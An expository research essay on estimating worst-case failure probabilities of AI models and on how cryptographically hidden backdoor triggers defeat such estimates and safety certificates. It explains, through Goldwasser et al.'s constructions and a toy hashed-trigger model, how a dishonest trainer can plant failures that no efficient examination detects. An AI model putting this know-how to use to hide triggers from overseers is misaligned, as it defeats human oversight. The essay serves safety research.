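# Worst-case failure probability against efficient adversaries, and backdoor triggers hidden by cryptography

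## Estimating how often a model fails when an adversary picks the inputs

The worst-case failure probability of an AI model is the highest probability of catastrophic behaviour that an adversary with realistic computing power can cause by choosing the model's inputs. Developers care about it because a model can behave well on every input they try and still fail on inputs that someone else knows how to make. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can plant such failures in certain models so that no practical examination reveals them, even one that covers every weight. This result casts doubt on whether anyone can compute the worst-case failure probability.

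A trained neural network is a program that depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, written θ. Given an input x, for instance a user's prompt, the model M returns an output M(x). A second program, the catastrophe detector C, reads that output and returns 1 if it counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. An input distribution D fixes how likely each possible input is. The failure probability of the model under D is

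Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

Models that answer partly at random fit the same frame, because one can count their random bits as part of the input.

This set-up comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay whose running example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. No one yet knows how to build a fully reliable C. The essay's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each proposed action with extra time, but it acknowledges that a much stronger model might produce harmful actions that the weaker one fails to recognise. Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that even with a perfect C, estimating how often it returns 1 would still be a hard problem.

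### What random testing can measure

The simplest method is to draw inputs from D, run the model on each, and take the fraction on which C returns 1. This works when failures are common, but not when they are rare. If a developer runs 10,000 test inputs and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If the true rate is 1 in a trillion, the chance is 99.999999%. The developer will most likely see zero failures in either case, so the test is unlikely to distinguish the two rates.

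A test run with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So 10,000 trials without a failure justify 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. Certifying a rate of 1 in a trillion the same way would require about 3 trillion trials without a failure.

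The difference matters a great deal after release. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 25,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in a trillion would produce about one every 400 days.

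Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always 0, so it cannot be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Larger tests lower this limit but do not remove it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model before its release, in a study of about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers do not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

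Some statistical methods can estimate rarer failures than plain counting can. *Importance sampling* draws from a distribution that makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small test sets to deployments up to a thousand times larger, but its forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, an assumption an adversary has every reason to break.

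### From one distribution to the worst case

A model's failure probability is defined relative to a distribution of inputs, and it can change enormously when only that distribution changes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve language models severely overuse computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially across prompt distributions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks (prompts that attackers use to get a model past its safety training) can make catastrophic failures much more common than in ordinary use.

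A model might fail only when the prompt contains one particular string of 20 letters. A tester who types random 20-letter strings would hit it about once in 2 × 10²⁸ attempts, while an attacker who knows the string would succeed every time. The same model therefore has a failure probability of almost zero under the tester's input distribution and 1 under the attacker's.

The shift can happen without an attacker. Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until its input indicates that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could feed it news articles with altered dates, but the rest of each article would not match the date, and a capable model might notice. They could widen the test distribution by randomising details nobody can predict, such as the name of the president, in the hope that some combination looks convincing. Taken to the limit, this leads to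 the uniform distribution over all possible inputs, which is certain to include any catastrophic input that exists but may give it a probability of 10⁻²⁸ or far less. A positive estimate under such a distribution would prove that a failure exists, but would give little indication of how often it will happen once someone looks for it.

A more direct approach is to consider many distributions and take the worst. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a *red team*, the people who try to make a model misbehave before release, as a process that turns random noise into inputs. A program of this kind is a *sampler*: it takes random bits, possibly along with other information, and produces an input for the model. Every sampler defines an input distribution. The set of samplers, or of the distributions they define, that one wants to guard against is the *adversary family*, written F here.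 The worst-case probability of a model with weights θ is then

V(θ) = sup over D in F of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

The symbol "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no member of the family exceeds. One can usually read it as "maximum".

Suppose ordinary traffic makes a model fail with probability 10⁻¹², an automated jailbreaking program does so with probability 10⁻⁶, and a program written by someone who knows a secret does so with probability 0.99. Then V is 0.99 if F contains all three samplers, but only 10⁻⁶ if F leaves out the program that uses the secret. A value of V therefore means little unless we know exactly which samplers F contains.

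An *estimator* is an efficient algorithm that outputs a number meant to approximate V. It does not have to find an input on which the model fails, which is the main reason to hope the project can succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Although finding an input that yields one chosen hash is computationally infeasible, one can easily estimate the probability of that hash on random inputs as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function's outputs as random.

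Accurately estimating such probabilities for arbitrary programs is also known to be at least NP-hard, so an efficient method would solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no efficient solution. The Alignment Research Center accepts this limit and seeks only an estimate good enough to catch a model that acts catastrophically on purpose. Its researchers hope to get one by also using the information available to the training process that produced the model. NP-hardness alone does not rule this out, because the hard instances might be odd programs that nobody would ever train. Backdoors are more troubling, since a backdoored model can look just like a normal one.

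### Backdoors, triggers and keys

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave on special inputs but work normally on the rest. A *trigger* is such an input, or the feature of an input that activates the mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built it so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, and the company could sell instructions for making that change to customers. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never have exactly the right digits.

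Formally, the backdoor in their paper consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces honest training and returns a classifier together with a *backdoor key*, which the trainer keeps secret. The second, Activate, takes an ordinary input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Both algorithms must be efficient, so someone who holds the key can produce any number of triggers, each with little computation.

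These backdoors differ from ordinary *adversarial examples*, the small input changes that fool many image classifiers, because using a backdoor is supposed to require the key. Anyone with enough skill may find and use an adversarial example that arises naturally in training. Some triggers have no key, however. For example, the model triggered by the year 2032 reacts to a fact that everyone will eventually know.

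### Efficient algorithms and indistinguishable models

Cryptographers define "efficient" in terms of a number n, the *security parameter*. Whoever sets up a cryptographic scheme chooses n, which for many schemes can be thought of as the length of the secret key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. It may use random bits. Trying all 2ⁿ possible keys is not efficient. For n = 128, n³ is about two million steps, which a laptop finishes in a moment, but 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

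A probability is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse polynomial. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. An efficient attacker can make only a polynomial number of attempts, so if each attempt succeeds with negligible probability, the probability that any of them succeeds is still negligible.

These definitions describe what happens as n grows, so for a real model of fixed size, somebody has to pick a large enough n, judging by the best known attacks. The guarantees also assume that the mathematical problems behind modern cryptography are hard, which nobody has proved.

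Two families of distributions, P and Q, are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other with more than a negligible advantage. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[A(z) = 1 for z from P] − Pr[A(z) = 1 for z from Q]| is negligible in n.

The distributions may still differ greatly. For example, a *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so someone with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always tell its output from true randomness. If the generator is secure, no one with limited time can tell the two apart.

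Goldwasser and colleagues apply this definition to trained models. They compare the models that come out of honest training with the models that come out of Backdoor, and call the backdoor undetectable if the two are computationally indistinguishable. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the examiner may look at:

- Under *black-box* access the examiner chooses inputs and sees the model's outputs, but never its weights.
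- Under *white-box* access the examiner receives the complete description of the model, including all of θ.

White-box undetectability is a stronger property than black-box undetectability. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that an examiner who has the weights can run every check available to one who can only query the model, and can also inspect the model's internals. The two terms describe the examiner's access, and the dishonest trainer controls the training in both cases.

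Counting a model's failures on samples from D is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor of either kind cannot noticeably change the result. If honest models almost never fail under D, then a backdoored model almost never does either, and its triggers must be vanishingly rare under D. The bank's accuracy check was therefore bound to find no problem.

V covers more than D, however, because the adversary family may include someone who holds the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of deep networks, a trainer with the key can have an exponentially large advantage over any efficient adversary who has the full model but no key. The backdoor also leaves the distribution of the weights almost unchanged, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell backdoored models from honestly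 trained ones. An estimator that reads every weight has more information than any user of the model, but without the key it may still be unable to estimate V when cryptography hides the trigger.

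## Four ways to define the inputs an efficient adversary can produce

V depends on the adversary family F, and "the inputs an efficient adversary can produce" can mean at least four things. These meanings differ even in a very simple model.

Suppose a model reads a string of 128 bits and behaves well on every string except one, s, which the training process chose uniformly at random. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use functions like this, which return 1 on a single string and 0 on all others, as an example in their study of backdoor detection. On uniformly random inputs the model fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. To recognise s, the model must store some information about it, and it can do so in two ways:

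- In the *plain version*, the weights contain s itself, and the model compares each input with it.
- In the *hashed version*, the weights contain only the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of s. The model hashes each input and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who reads the weights sees the hash, but the only known way to get from there to s is to guess strings, which would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average.

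A control model makes the same comparison as the hashed version but stores 256 random bits in place of a hash. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so almost certainly no input's hash matches the stored bits and the control never fails.

| Adversary family | What the adversary may use | V, plain version | V, hashed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small circuits | Anything, including s | 1 | 1 |
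| Public samplers, averaged over training runs | The weights and a program fixed before training | 1 | About 3 × 10⁻²⁷ with time for a trillion guesses |
| Key-holding samplers | The weights and whatever the trainer kept | 1 | 1 if the trainer kept s, otherwise as for public samplers |
| Describable distributions | A description of the inputs, with no need to produce them | 1 if the description may refer to the weights, almost 0 if not | 1 if the description may refer to the weights, almost 0 if not |

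### All small circuits

Complexity theorists often model an efficient adversary as a small *circuit*, a fixed arrangement of logic gates whose size is the number of gates. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's risk against a class of attackers, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The risk is the supremum, over all attackers in the class, of the probability that the attacker wins. If winning means causing a catastrophe, this is almost the definition of V.

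For a single fixed model, an adversary limited to small circuits can do as well as one with unlimited computing power, if the size limit leaves room for one input. A circuit can ignore its random bits and always output the same 128 constants. One of these hard-wired samplers outputs s and makes the model fail every time, so V is 1 for both the plain and the hashed version, whether or not anyone could find that circuit. In general, V is 1 when any failing input exists and 0 when none does.

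Computing V for this family is as hard as *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. Given a formula, one can build a model that reads an assignment and fails exactly when the formula is true under that assignment. V is then 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none, so an estimator that always came within 0.49 of V would solve an NP-complete problem. Even the hashed toy model is difficult, because it differs from the control only in whether its 256 stored bits are the hash of some 128-bit string, and no one knows an efficient way to check that.

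Garg and colleagues also use circuits, but their definition does not collapse, because the attacker's circuit is fixed before the challenger trains the classifier. The challenger then draws a fresh example x and gives it to the attacker. The attacker wins by returning an input that differs from x in only a few bits and that the classifier mislabels without flagging it as tampered with. In their main construction, every example carries a digital signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute) and the public key for checking it, and each example gets a new pair of keys. A small circuit cannot store forged signatures for all the keys that might come up.

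They prove that there is a classifier that efficient attackers almost never fool, although attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time. They also prove a converse, that if the examples come from an efficient process, any such gap between the two kinds of attacker would let someone generate solvable logical formulas whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. So if every NP problem were easy on typical instances, limiting the attacker's computing power would make no difference.

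Even when hard problems exist, limiting the adversary to efficient computation does not always protect the classifier. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that if inputs have n independent parts and a classifier errs on a constant fraction of inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make nearly all of them fail by changing only about √n parts of each. The theorem applies only when the starting error rate is far above 2⁻¹²⁸, so it does not cover a model with a single trigger.

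Another line of work limits the computing power of the learner. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and can be identified from relatively few training examples, but no algorithm that learns from statistical averages of the data can find it efficiently. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, proved a similar result for all efficient learners, under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results offer a reason why honest training may produce vulnerable models. V measures what an attacker can do to an existing model, which these results do not limit.

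### Public samplers

A more realistic family would contain only programs that somebody could actually write. A *public sampler* is a program A of at most L bits that receives the weights θ and some random bits r, runs for at most T steps and outputs an input for the model. For this family,

V(θ) = max over A of Pr[C(M(A(θ, r))) = 1], where r is random.

The program receives the weights because anyone can download the weights of many models, and because some of the best attacks use them.

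The time limit stops the program from trying all 2¹²⁸ strings. The length limit addresses the same problem that arises with circuits. For any fixed model that has a trigger, some program barely longer than the trigger already contains it.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) examines the same difficulty for hash functions. Two different inputs with the same hash form a *collision*, and cryptographers rely on hash functions for which nobody can find one. But a hash function turns strings of any length into a fixed number of bits, so collisions must exist, and some short, fast program prints one. The function is secure because nobody knows how to write that program. Rogaway points out that a mathematical definition cannot easily refer to what people know.

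The usual remedy is to define security for a family of hash functions, each identified by a public key. The attacker must choose a program before a random key selects the function, so no short program can contain a collision for every key. Alternatively, one can require a single program to work for every output length n. The program's length stays fixed while the collisions grow, so it cannot contain them all. This requirement, however, does not cover one particular function with one output length.

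Rogaway prefers to prove theorems that give an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. The recipe for the hashed toy model is immediate, because any program that makes the model fail has found a string with the stored hash. This guarantee is useful for a single fixed model and needs no limit on program length, but it does not give a number for V.

A length limit does give a number, at least when it is very tight. A program that ignores the weights can output at most two different strings with probability 1/2 or more each, because its output probabilities sum to 1. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such programs of at most 100 bits, so together they can do this for fewer than 2¹⁰² of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings, or about one in 67 million. A randomly chosen s is therefore almost certainly not one of those strings.

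But 100 bits is less than 13 bytes, and useful attack programs are much longer. A one-kilobyte program can hold dozens of 128-bit strings, so a limit loose enough to allow realistic attacks will also allow a program with s written into it.

The alternative is to fix the program first and then average its success over many training runs:

V(Train) = sup over A of E[Pr[C(M(A(θ, r))) = 1]], where E averages over the weights θ that training produces.

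A one-kilobyte program can contain at most 64 strings of 128 bits. The chance that a later training run picks one of them is at most 64 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. In the hashed version, the program can also guess strings and check them against the stored hash, but with time for a trillion guesses it succeeds with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. In the plain version, a short program that copies s out of the weights succeeds every time.

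The order of the two steps matters, because picking the best program for each training run and then averaging would give 1 again. Christiano and colleagues impose a similar order in their work on backdoors, where the trigger is random and the attacker must choose the original function before learning the trigger. They show that if the attacker could choose the function afterwards, a defender facing the one-string functions above could do no better than guess.

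Averaging also gives sensible results for shared triggers. If every training run produced a model that misbehaves when the year is 2032, a program with that date written into it would succeed every time, and it should count because anyone could write it.

The drawback is that the average describes a training process, while a developer usually wants to know about one model. An average of 0.001 could mean that every run produces a model that fails once in a thousand attempts, or that one run in a thousand produces a model that fails every time. Cryptographers face the same mismatch. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a blog post on the puzzle, points out that papers typically give hash functions keys in a way unrelated to how people use the functions. Rogaway notes that the US standards agency NIST never said it had picked SHA-1, a widely used hash function, at random from a family. That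 objection is weaker for neural networks, because developers do start training from random weights and shuffle the data.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also settled for average accuracy. An estimator has to answer questions about a model in different *contexts*, which are additional inputs that it receives, but it only has to be accurate on average over random contexts. A context could encode an arbitrary program, and ARC considers it unreasonable to expect good estimates for the worst possible program without advice about how it works.

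### The mixture bound

Checking every public sampler separately would be hopeless, since there are about 2^L of them. A single distribution can stand in for them all. Let U be the distribution that results from the following steps:

1. Choose a program A with probability 2^−|A|, where |A| is its length in bits.
2. Give it the weights and fresh random bits, and run it for at most T steps.
3. Use its output as the input to the model.

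The probabilities in the first step add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which is easy to arrange. Any remaining probability, and any run that produces no input, counts as no failure.

Write D_A for the input distribution of program A and p(D) for the model's failure probability under D. Then

p(U) = Σ 2^−|A| p(D_A), where the sum runs over all programs.

No term in the sum is negative, so p(U) is at least as large as any one of them. For every program A, therefore, 2^−|A| p(D_A) ≤ p(U), or

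p(D_A) ≤ 2^|A| p(U).

This is the mixture bound. If an estimator shows that p(U) is small enough, we know that no short program can make the model fail often, without having to find the best attack. But the required precision grows quickly with program length. Proving that no program of up to 100 bits succeeds more than 1% of the time requires showing that p(U) is below about 8 × 10⁻³³. For programs of up to one kilobyte, the threshold is around 10⁻²⁴⁶⁸.

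In the hashed version of the toy model, a program in U can print s only if it contains s, which takes about 128 bits, or guesses it, which has probability 2⁻¹²⁸ per guess. So p(U) is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, up to a factor that depends on the programming language and the time limit, while for the control it is 0. An estimator must resolve differences of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to detect the trigger.

Treating SHA-256 as a random function, as Wu and Hilton do, does not help here. It gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a random input matches the stored value, for both the hashed version and the control. The true probabilities are 2⁻¹²⁸ for the hashed version and 0 for the control. Both errors are tiny, but the bound for a 128-bit program multiplies them by 2¹²⁸, which makes the error for the hashed version about 1.

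p(U) is far higher for the plain version. Suppose the weights take up a trillion bits. Stating where s begins takes about 40 bits. If the instruction to copy the next 128 bits takes another 20, a 60-bit program makes the model fail every time, so p(U) is at least 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. Failures are still much too rare to find by sampling from U, but p(U) is more than 10²⁰ times its value for the hashed version. The mixture therefore distinguishes a trigger that anyone can read in the weights from one that cryptography protects. The time limit creates this difference, because a short program with time for 2¹²⁸ guesses would find s in both versions.

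### Where the idea comes from

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting outputs by the length of the programs that produce them, as a foundation for prediction. Without a time limit, nobody can compute the resulting distribution. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, studied a version that runs each program for at most T steps. This version is essentially U for programs that do not see any weights.

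They also argued for considering a broad class of distributions, the *samplable* ones, which an efficient program can generate from coin flips. Much of the earlier theory of average-case hardness had considered only distributions whose probabilities an efficient algorithm can compute. For some samplable distributions, no efficient algorithm can even tell the most likely outputs from impossible ones. But samplable distributions are exactly the ones that realistic programs can generate, which is also the reason to define V in terms of samplers.

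*Average-Case Complexity* (2006), a survey of the field, summarises the consequence of their main theorem: if one specific, somewhat artificial NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random instances, then all NP problems are easy on average under all samplable distributions. This does not make uniform inputs enough for testing a model, because the proof translates each problem into a different one, and a developer has to evaluate the model as it is. The plain toy model, for example, fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ on uniform inputs and with probability 1 on the output of a 60-bit program.

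Another result by Impagliazzo and Levin bears directly on the mixture bound. Sampling from their time-limited distribution is easy, since one only has to flip coins and run the resulting program, but computing the probability of a given string is much harder. They proved that an efficient algorithm can compute such probabilities accurately, for typical strings from any samplable source, if and only if *one-way functions* do not exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs, and modern cryptography depends on them. An estimator for the hashed toy model has to do a similar calculation without having the string whose probability it needs.

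In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) later measured how closely a mixture of this kind covers all samplable distributions. They gave each string x the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a polynomial time limit. Some samplable distribution gives every string of n bits at least this weight divided by about n³. They also proved, assuming that certain problems require very large circuits, that a string's weight is at most a polynomial factor smaller than its probability under any given samplable distribution.

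An efficient program can produce a string with high probability only if the string has a short description that a fast program can expand. *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu, Oliveira and Zimand, 2022) proves a version of this without unproven assumptions. If an efficient sampler outputs a string with probability δ, the string has a fast description of about log₂(1/δ) bits, plus a small overhead. The description works for most choices of a random string shared by the description's writer and reader. If a short sampler that ignored the weights produced s 1% of the time, s would have a description of about 7 bits plus overhead, and almost no random 128-bit string has a description that short.

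Distributions like U are so broad that averaging over them resembles taking the worst case. Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved this for running times in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*. They showed that under the version with no time limit, any algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time. This makes U attractive for estimating V, but it is also a reason not to expect p(U) to be easy to estimate.

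### Key-holding samplers

A public sampler knows only what the weights reveal. A dishonest trainer may know more, so a *key-holding sampler* also receives the backdoor key k. Its worst-case probability is

V(θ, k) = max over A of Pr[C(M(A(θ, k, r))) = 1], where r is random.

In the hashed toy model, the key is s. A sampler that is given s and outputs it makes the model fail every time, but the best public sampler almost never does.

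This quantity depends on both the weights and the key, so the weights alone need not determine it. Suppose half of all trainers keep s and the other half erase it as soon as training ends. Both groups release models with exactly the same distribution of weights, but the worst-case probability is 1 if the trainer kept s and almost 0 if the trainer erased it. An estimator given only the weights cannot distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited computing power. An estimate of 1/2 would be off by almost exactly 1/2 in both.

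Taking the maximum over all possible keys would make the quantity a function of the weights. But one of the possible 128-bit keys is s, so the answer would be 1 whenever a trigger exists, just as for small circuits. Averaging over the keys that might have come with the given weights would give 1/2 in the example. This average is a sensible statement of uncertainty, but it depends on how many trainers keep their keys, which cannot be learned by inspecting the model.

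Cryptographers have long known that generating a problem can give someone an advantage in solving it. Impagliazzo and Levin, drawing on earlier work, distinguish problems that are hard for other people from those that are hard even for the person who made them. The person who generates a problem can keep the random bits used to make it, and these may contain information that the finished problem does not, such as a backdoor key.

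Garg and colleagues first tried signing every example in their construction with the same secret key, so only a sampler holding that key could generate examples. They wanted a distribution that anyone could sample, so they gave each example its own keys. A dishonest trainer, by contrast, benefits from a distribution that outsiders cannot sample.

### Distributions that no one can sample yet

ARC also wants to include input distributions that can be described exactly but that no one, including the trainer, can currently sample from. In the training scheme it uses as a starting point, one process adjusts the input distribution D to make catastrophes more likely while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. ARC argues that D must be able to represent these distributions so that developers can remove bad behaviour on an input such as the factors of the large public number RSA-2048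 before anyone can produce it.

One definition uses a fast program R that checks whether an input meets some description, and takes the uniform distribution over all inputs that pass. R only has to recognise such an input, not find one.

The result then depends on what R may refer to. If R may use the weights, it can run the model and the catastrophe detector and accept exactly the inputs that cause a catastrophe. This takes a few lines of code for any model, so V would again be 1 whenever a failing input exists, and the family would be no more informative than the family of small circuits.

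If someone has to write R before training, V is almost 0 for both versions of the toy model. To give s a probability of at least 1/2, R must accept s and at most one other string, and a description written in advance has almost no chance of singling out a string that training later picks at random. The factors of a public number still count, because their description is the same for every model. This restricted family covers facts about the world that an adversary might discover later, but excludes arbitrary strings that only the model recognises.

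An estimator for this family would be hard to check. With public samplers, a developer can at least run some of the programs and compare the results with the estimate, but that test is impossible if no one can sample from D.

### Why distance is a poor substitute

A statistician might avoid programs and keys altogether and let F contain every distribution close to the ordinary one. A common measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new distribution Q and an ordinary distribution P, it is

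KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), where the sum runs over all inputs x.

The divergence is measured in nats, and one bit equals about 0.69 nats. It is 0 when Q and P are identical, and it grows as Q puts more probability on inputs that are rare under P.

Take P to be the uniform distribution over 128-bit strings, and suppose Q raises the probability of s from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 1%. The cheapest way to do this is to shrink the probabilities of all other strings by the same proportion. The divergence is then

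0.01 × ln(0.01/2⁻¹²⁸) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/(1 − 2⁻¹²⁸)) ≈ 0.84 − 0.01 = 0.83 nats.

The change multiplies the probability of s by more than 10³⁶, but the formula takes the logarithm of that factor, which is only about 84, and multiplies it by 0.01. The formula gives almost as large a value, 0.69 nats, for always setting the first bit of the input to 0, and 1.39 nats for setting the first two bits. Any limit that allows an adversary to fix two bits, a minor change, therefore also allows it to produce the trigger s with a probability of more than 1.6%, or about once in 60 attempts.

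*Total variation distance*, the largest advantage any test can have in telling two distributions apart, has the same weakness. Raising the probability of s to 1% changes the distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.01.

Neither measure accounts for how hard s is to find. The plain and hashed versions get the same worst-case probability because it depends only on how often the model fails under P, not on whether anyone can read the trigger from the weights or whether the trainer kept a key. The measures do not make estimation easier either. With a limit of 0.83 nats, V is 1% for the hashed version and 0 for the control, so an accurate estimator would still have to determine whether a trigger exists.

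A tighter limit does not solve the problem. Keeping the probability of s below one in a million would require a limit of about 0.00007 nats. If one feature of the inputs followed a bell curve, that limit would not allow its average to move by even 2% of a standard deviation. Ordinary changes in how people use a model would easily exceed it.

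## When an undetectable backdoor rules out estimating the worst case

The hashed toy model has a trigger, and its control almost certainly has none. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two models, no efficient estimator can give the correct worst-case failure probability for both. The same argument applies to any training process that a dishonest trainer can imitate with an undetectable backdoor, as long as the backdoor changes V. The proof below is a short reduction from the published definitions of Goldwasser and colleagues, not a theorem from their paper.

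### The reduction

Let Train be the honest training algorithm that Backdoor imitates. The argument uses four numbers:

- ε is the largest advantage that any efficient algorithm has in telling weights produced by Train from weights produced by Backdoor.
- a is an upper limit on V for honest models.
- b is a lower limit on V for backdoored models, and is larger than a.
- η is the largest probability with which either limit fails. An honest model has V above a with probability at most η, and a backdoored model has V below b with probability at most η.

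Suppose an estimator reads the weights. Call it badly wrong on a model if its output differs from V by (b − a)/2 or more. Write p_H for the probability that it is badly wrong on an honest model and p_B for the probability that it is badly wrong on a backdoored one. Then

p_H + p_B ≥ 1 − 2η − ε.

The proof turns the estimator into a test for backdoors:

1. Run the estimator. Output 1 if the estimate is at least (a + b)/2, and 0 otherwise. This adds one comparison, so the test is efficient if the estimator is.
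2. Suppose the test outputs 1 on an honest model. If V is at most a, the estimate is too high by at least (b − a)/2. The test therefore outputs 1 on honest models with probability at most p_H + η.
3. Suppose the test outputs 0 on a backdoored model. If V is at least b, the estimate is too low by more than (b − a)/2. The test therefore outputs 0 on backdoored models with probability at most p_B + η, and 1 with probability at least 1 − p_B − η.
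4. The probabilities of outputting 1 on the two kinds of model differ by at most ε. So (1 − p_B − η) − (p_H + η) ≤ ε, which rearranges to the claim.

Because the test never computes V, the argument works for any adversary family, however hard V is to calculate, and even if V depends on a backdoor key that the estimator does not have.

Suppose a = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, b = 1, and η and ε are negligible. An attacker who tried a trillion inputs against an honest model would have less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of causing a catastrophe, while the key-holder succeeds every time against a backdoored model. Half the gap between a and b is 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰¹, or almost 0.5. An estimator that is badly wrong on only 1% of honest models must then be badly wrong on about 99% of backdoored ones.

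An estimator that ignores the weights and always outputs 0 is never badly wrong on honest models and always badly wrong on backdoored ones, so its two error probabilities sum to 1. An estimator that reads every weight can reduce that sum by at most 2η + ε.

In the toy example with an adversary who knows s, a is 0, b is 1 and η is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If nothing works better than guessing, ε is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ for an examiner with time for a trillion guesses.

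ε depends on how much computation the examiner can use, and an estimator for a large model might use a great deal. With 10²⁶ operations, it could try every 64-bit key, spending several million operations on each. The same number of operations would cover fewer than one in a trillion 128-bit keys, even at one operation per key. A trainer who wants to defeat estimators that use this much computation has to choose a long enough key.

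When both a and b are small, the ratio between the estimate and the truth matters more than the difference. If V is at most 10⁻¹² for honest models and at least 10⁻⁶ for backdoored ones, half the gap is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the threshold at √(ab) instead, the same four steps show that the estimator is wrong by a factor of at least √(b/a), with probabilities that again sum to at least 1 − 2η − ε. The factor is 1,000 in this example and about 10¹⁵ for a = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and b = 1.

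### What this means for safety certificates

A developer might not need an accurate estimate, because a low upper bound on V that the developer could trust would be enough to approve a model. Suppose an efficient algorithm reads the weights and outputs an upper bound that is valid for all but a fraction δ of backdoored models.

Since V is at least b for nearly all of these backdoored models, the algorithm must give them a bound of b or more with probability at least 1 − δ − η. Anyone can check whether the bound is at least b, which makes this a test for backdoors, so the probability that the bound is at least b can differ by at most ε between backdoored and honest models. Honest models therefore also receive a bound of b or more with probability at least 1 − δ − η − ε.

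If b is 1 and the certificate is wrong on at most 1% of backdoored models, then about 99% of honest models get a bound of 1, which is useless because no probability is greater than 1. A certificate that gives 90% of honest models a bound below b also gives about 90% of backdoored models a bound below b, and nearly all of those bounds are false.

This applies only to honest models trained with the algorithm that the backdoor imitates. A certificate could still be useful for models trained with a different algorithm, if nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor in them.

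### The two conditions

The argument needs two things to be true:

- **Indistinguishability.** No efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honest ones when it has everything the estimator sees. For an estimator that reads the weights, black-box undetectability is not enough. If the estimator also sees the training data or a record of the training run, these must look the same too.
- **A value gap.** The worst-case probability must be much higher for backdoored models than for honest ones, under the adversary family that V uses.

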